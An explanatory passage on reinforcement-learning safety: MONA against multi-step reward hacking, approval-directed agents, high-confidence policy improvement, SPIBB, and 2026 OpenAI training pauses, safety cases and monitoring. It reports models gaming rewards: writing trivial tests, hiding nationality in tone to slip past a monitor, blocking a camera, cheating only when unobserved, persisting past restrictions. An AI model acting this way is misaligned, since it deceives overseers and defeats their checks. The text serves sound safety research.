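An overseer can also compare the trained policy with the reference policy and use the formula behind DPO to work out what rewards would explain the change. Suppose β is 0.1 and training made one answer 148 times as likely but left another unchanged. The first answer's reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 148 ≈ 0.5. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the numbers are rough, but an overseer can still use them to see which kinds of answer training has favoured. This comparison is especially useful for DPO, which keeps no record of rewards.

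### Replacing future reward with an overseer's forecast

Checks like these look for bad behaviour after training has produced it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the evaluation so that training gives the agent less reason to learn such behaviour. It focuses on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more steps to earn a high return that no single step could earn alone. For example, an agent might tamper with a test and later benefit from the tampering.

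Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. In terms of generalised policy iteration, a person's judgement replaces the part of policy evaluation that looks beyond the next step.

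In the two-state example, suppose the overseer forecasts a value of 10 for A and 20 for B, and that approval is 0.9 times the forecast for the next state. In A, "stay" scores 1 + 9 = 10 and "move" scores 0 + 18 = 18, so the agent learns to move. If the overseer thought B was worth only 9, "move" would score 8.1 and the agent would stay. No later reward could correct this mistake, because MONA doesn't use later rewards to judge earlier actions.

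Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent should therefore have no reason to disable an off switch to earn more reward later, unless the overseer approves. But it still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate the current action.

### MONA in three environments

The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning used the second step's reward to train the first step as well.

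In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on unseen, high-quality tests.

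Suppose that the model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Both kinds of test earn 1 for correctness, so the two steps together earn an average of 1.6 with thorough tests and 1.95 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, writing either kind of test earns 1, so training favours neither. The better result therefore probably depends partly on how the model wrote tests before training.

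In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. By design, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

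The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

The third environment was a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and pushed both into the hole for twice the reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. With noise added to the approval, the agent sometimes had to plan several steps ahead to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning distance at which the agent did well without learning the hack.

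These tests are small, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them to make multi-step hacks possible. The tests show that MONA can prevent such hacks, but not how common the hacks are in ordinary training.

### Approval must not depend on outcomes

When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision on the loan applications and based approval on the result, the hack came back. The model learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. This is Monte Carlo evaluation, and its accuracy causes the problem, because a hack really does raise the measured reward.

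The table lists their options from safest to least safe. Their main experiments with language models used the second.

| How the overseer forms the forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose benefits they can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
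| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or, in the programming task, hard-coding the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Nor does MONA guarantee good behaviour over many steps, since a model may have learned to pursue long-term aims in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's concern that a network trained on single steps could still learn to plan internally.

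### Does the overseer's foresight limit the policy?

The main objection to MONA is that the agent can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably not have found it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they expect it to be most useful for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

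Still, the agent can do better than the overseer. In the two-state example, the forecasts of 10 and 20 are the exact values for an overseer who always stays put. That overseer earns 10 from A, but an agent trained on the forecasts moves to B and earns 18. This is one step of policy iteration, so if the forecasts are exact for the overseer's policy, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the overseer in every state. If the forecasts are wrong, the agent may do worse.

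MONA builds on an idea that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 and that appears on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by whichever is weaker, the agent or the overseer.

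The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 to crossing a bridge that will collapse, the expected rating is about −9, and the agent stays off the bridge.

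Christiano replies that the agent only predicts the overseer's rating, so it can predict what the overseer would say after hours of thought, with powerful computers and many assistants. Earlier approval-directed agents could also help to oversee later ones. If the overseer's ratings are careless, Christiano expects the agent to perform poorly rather than to pursue a harmful goal.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano later connected this kind of gradual improvement with AlphaGo Zero. An overseer helped by several copies of the current model could replace the search, and a new model could learn to imitate the result. He suggested that researchers could build a candidate solution to the alignment problem directly into AlphaGo Zero's architecture and test it.

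A stronger overseer can approve better plans, but this can bring back the problem MONA tries to avoid. Christiano notes that an agent made of many approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand. He counts this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a person to understand the whole plan. The imitation step adds another risk, because a network can match the approved behaviour throughout training and still do something else in a new situation, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved.

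## Can a policy update be tested before it is adopted?

A developer can test each new policy and keep the old one unless the data show that the new one is no worse. The test doesn't depend on how training produced the policy, so it can catch a bad update even when the value estimates behind it were wrong. But small gains and rare failures take a lot of data to measure, and the test's stated confidence level holds only if the test resembles real use.

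### How many episodes does a test need?

Suppose that every episode has a return between 0 and 1, and that long use has shown the old policy's average to be 0.70. We run the new policy for n fresh episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, we can be 1 − δ confident that its expected return is at least

observed average − √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the risk of error that we accept. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 episodes give a margin of 0.039. If the new policy averages 0.72, the lower bound is 0.681, so we keep the old policy. With about 3,750 episodes, the margin falls to 0.02 and the same average would pass.

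| Observed gain | Episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 600 |
| 0.02 | 3,750 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million |

A policy whose true gain is 0.02 would fail the 3,750-episode test about half the time, because its observed gain is often a little lower. With 15,000 episodes, it would pass at least 95% of the time. If we also have to estimate the old policy's return, we need about 7,500 episodes of each policy for an observed gain of 0.02 to pass.

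A test can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. So 1,000 runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. A system that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

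### High-confidence policy improvement

Running an untested policy can be costly or dangerous, so it would help to test it on episodes that the old policy has already produced. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give a procedure for this. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return, such as the old policy's average, and a risk δ. The algorithm then does the following:

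1. It puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using only the training set, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test. This is the candidate.
3. Using only the test set, it computes a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at least the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

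The algorithm tests only one candidate because every extra test is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

### Importance weighting

To estimate the new policy's return from the old policy's episodes, the algorithm counts an episode more heavily if the new policy would produce it more often. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, leaving the importance weight

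w = the product, over all steps, of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Averaging w times the return over episodes from the old policy gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, without a model of the environment. If the old policy never tries some action that the new one takes, and returns can't be negative, the estimate is too low on average, which is a cautious error.

The difficulty is that w is a product, so modest differences at each step compound. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies w by 1.2 or 0.8.

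| Steps in the episode | Median weight | Largest weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.2 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 8 × 10⁷ | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The average weight is always 1, but when episodes are long, almost all of that average comes from extremely rare episodes, which a realistic dataset won't contain. An answer of 1,000 tokens is an episode of 1,000 steps, so this method gives little information about a language model that has changed noticeably throughout its answers. Sampling new answers and scoring them is usually easier.

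Hoeffding's margin also grows in proportion to the largest possible value, so even ten-step episodes would need about 38 times as much data as a direct test. Thomas and colleagues instead cap very large weighted returns, using a bound from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. They also tried two approximate methods, a t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average might vary. These give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ.

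In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, no new policy passed the test under the strict bound with 50 episodes, but some did with 900. The search for a candidate policy tends to overfit when data are scarce, and limiting how far the candidate could move from the old policy reduced the number of episodes needed from 900 to 400. When Thomas and colleagues ran the procedure repeatedly, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Of the policies that passed the bootstrap version in Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% were worse than the minimum, and the allowed rate was 5%. They found no such errors in a small grid world or in an advertising problem built from a company's data.

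### Testing every update

If each update has at most a probability δ of adopting a bad policy, the probability of adopting at least one over k updates is at most kδ. The 2015 paper gave this bound as 2δ, which *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total risk at 5% over 100 updates, each test could have a risk of only 0.05%, and certifying an observed gain of 0.02 would take about 9,500 fresh episodes instead of 3,750.

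Testing each update is impractical for gradient methods because they make thousands of small ones. If 10,000 updates together raise the return from 0 to 1, the average gain is 0.0001. Certifying a gain that small takes about 150 million episodes, even if the 95% confidence applies only to that one update. Trust-region bounds avoid this testing by limiting the size of each update in advance, but they guarantee improvement only for tiny updates. In practice, a developer can test only occasional checkpoints, each the result of many updates.

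Allowing a small loss at each checkpoint reduces the data needed, but the losses can add up. If each checkpoint may be 0.02 worse than the last, 50 checkpoints could take the return from 1 to 0. Comparing every checkpoint with the original policy prevents this.

Reusing test data weakens the guarantee too. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the test episodes from earlier rounds because discarding them would have left too few. But earlier test results had influenced which policies collected later data, so the strict guarantee covered only the period up to the first change of policy. The same problem arises when a developer checks every checkpoint against one benchmark and changes the training according to the scores.

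### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method, SPIBB, that limits how much the improvement step can change the policy where data are scarce. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state of a fixed dataset. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

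Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third looks best but has been tried only twice. A greedy policy would always take the third action. SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two looks better. The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a policy near its starting point, but the penalty's strength doesn't depend on how many human comparisons cover an answer.

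Laroche and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2 / N) × log(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain

V is the largest possible return, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. For a fixed V, the first term grows only in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards matter. By contrast, the paper cites a result that methods using importance weights need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

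Their main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. The old policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. They generated 100,000 random datasets, used each of several methods to train a policy on each dataset, and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Ordinary policy iteration on a model estimated from the data beat the old policy on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome made them look good. A variant of SPIBB that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely tried action outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. The version of SPIBB with the proof did slightly worse than this variant and fell below the old policy on some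 of the smallest datasets when N was low.

The theorem doesn't explain this success. For this grid with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, one of the thresholds used in the experiments, the first term of ζ is about 128, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to each state-action pair. The variant that performed best has no such proof, so the evidence for SPIBB at realistic thresholds is experimental.

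Caution helps most when the old policy is good. On random problems with a good old policy, only the SPIBB methods did reasonably well in the worst 1% of runs. When the old policy was poor, ordinary policy iteration was also safe, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. Another cautious method, which optimised for the worst plausible model, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal.

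A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a softer limit and reports safer and better policies on average.

Counting works poorly for language models because long texts almost never repeat exactly. Nearly every count would be zero, so SPIBB would return the old policy unchanged. Laroche and colleagues avoided this problem in a simulated helicopter task by counting nearby states as partial matches. With a neural network and a high enough threshold, SPIBB improved on the old policy both on average and in the worst 10% of runs, whereas ordinary DQN produced a worse policy than the old one. Applying the same approach to a language model would require defining which texts count as similar.

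### What the confidence level leaves out

A 95% confidence level covers only bad luck in sampling. It also relies on assumptions that more episodes of the same kind can't check.

The test cases have to resemble the tasks the model will face in use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of task, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases but 1 in 100 tasks in use. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests include none of these tasks. If the model passes them all, the developer would conclude that its failure rate is below 0.3%, when in use it is at least 1%. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate when the environment changes over time.

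*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing tests missed new kinds of failure in a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The failures appeared during limited internal use. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers also need limited, monitored deployment and a way to undo it.

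The return also has to include serious harms, but even then a rare harm barely changes the average. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 85% but makes it delete a user's files once in 1,000 runs. Even if each of those runs scores zero, they lower the average by at most 0.001, so the update easily passes a test of average return. Serious harms therefore need separate limits and tests.

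Finally, the policy must behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment behaved honestly in the supervisor's simulation and cheated afterwards. Running more tests would not expose such a policy.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases for decisions about both developing and deploying models. A lower bound on return could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the developer would also have to defend the assumptions behind the bound.

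In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Some of the guidelines address the assumptions above. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should measure whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Thomas and colleagues' separate test set serves a similar purpose, since a check is less informative once training has optimised against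 it.

The decision depends on judgement rather than a fixed statistical rule. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

### Checks during training and before release

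OpenAI had already paused training twice before it published these guidelines. In August 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the possible hacking ability of its upcoming Astra model as reasons. A second pause followed in September, and training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

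Israel National News reports in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* that OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety requirements. OpenAI made this decision after the updates that produced the model.

The table compares these checks with Thomas and colleagues' test.

| Check | When it happens | What it can stop |
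|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | Before each proposed policy replaces the old one | That policy; the old one stays in use |
| OpenAI's monitoring of tool use | While a model trains or takes a test | The activity that raised the alert |
| Training safety case | Before a frontier run continues | The run |
| August and September pauses | During training, after incidents or signs of new risk | Training, until safeguards improve |
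| Alignment evaluation for Astra | Before wider use inside OpenAI | The wider use |
| Decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | The release |

Monitoring comes closest to a check between updates, but it looks for bad actions and doesn't test whether each new policy is better than the last. OpenAI's system examines every token that a monitored model produces, which takes an estimated 20% more computation. Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The model may already have acted by then, whereas Thomas and colleagues can reject a policy before it acts.

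A check before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also observes that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to help establish best practice but is not trying to impose requirements. A model whose release is rejected also still exists, and it may already have produced data for other models or graded their answers. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that developers should be able to trace all such uses.

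By November, OpenAI had added more checks before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company says it also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The Insider adds that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

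OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claims that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

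The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. 1,000 sessions without an alert rule out attempt rates above about 0.3% if the monitor catches every attempt at subversion, but only rates above about 0.6% if it catches half. The calculation works only if the monitor catches real attempts as often as it caught the developer's test attempts.
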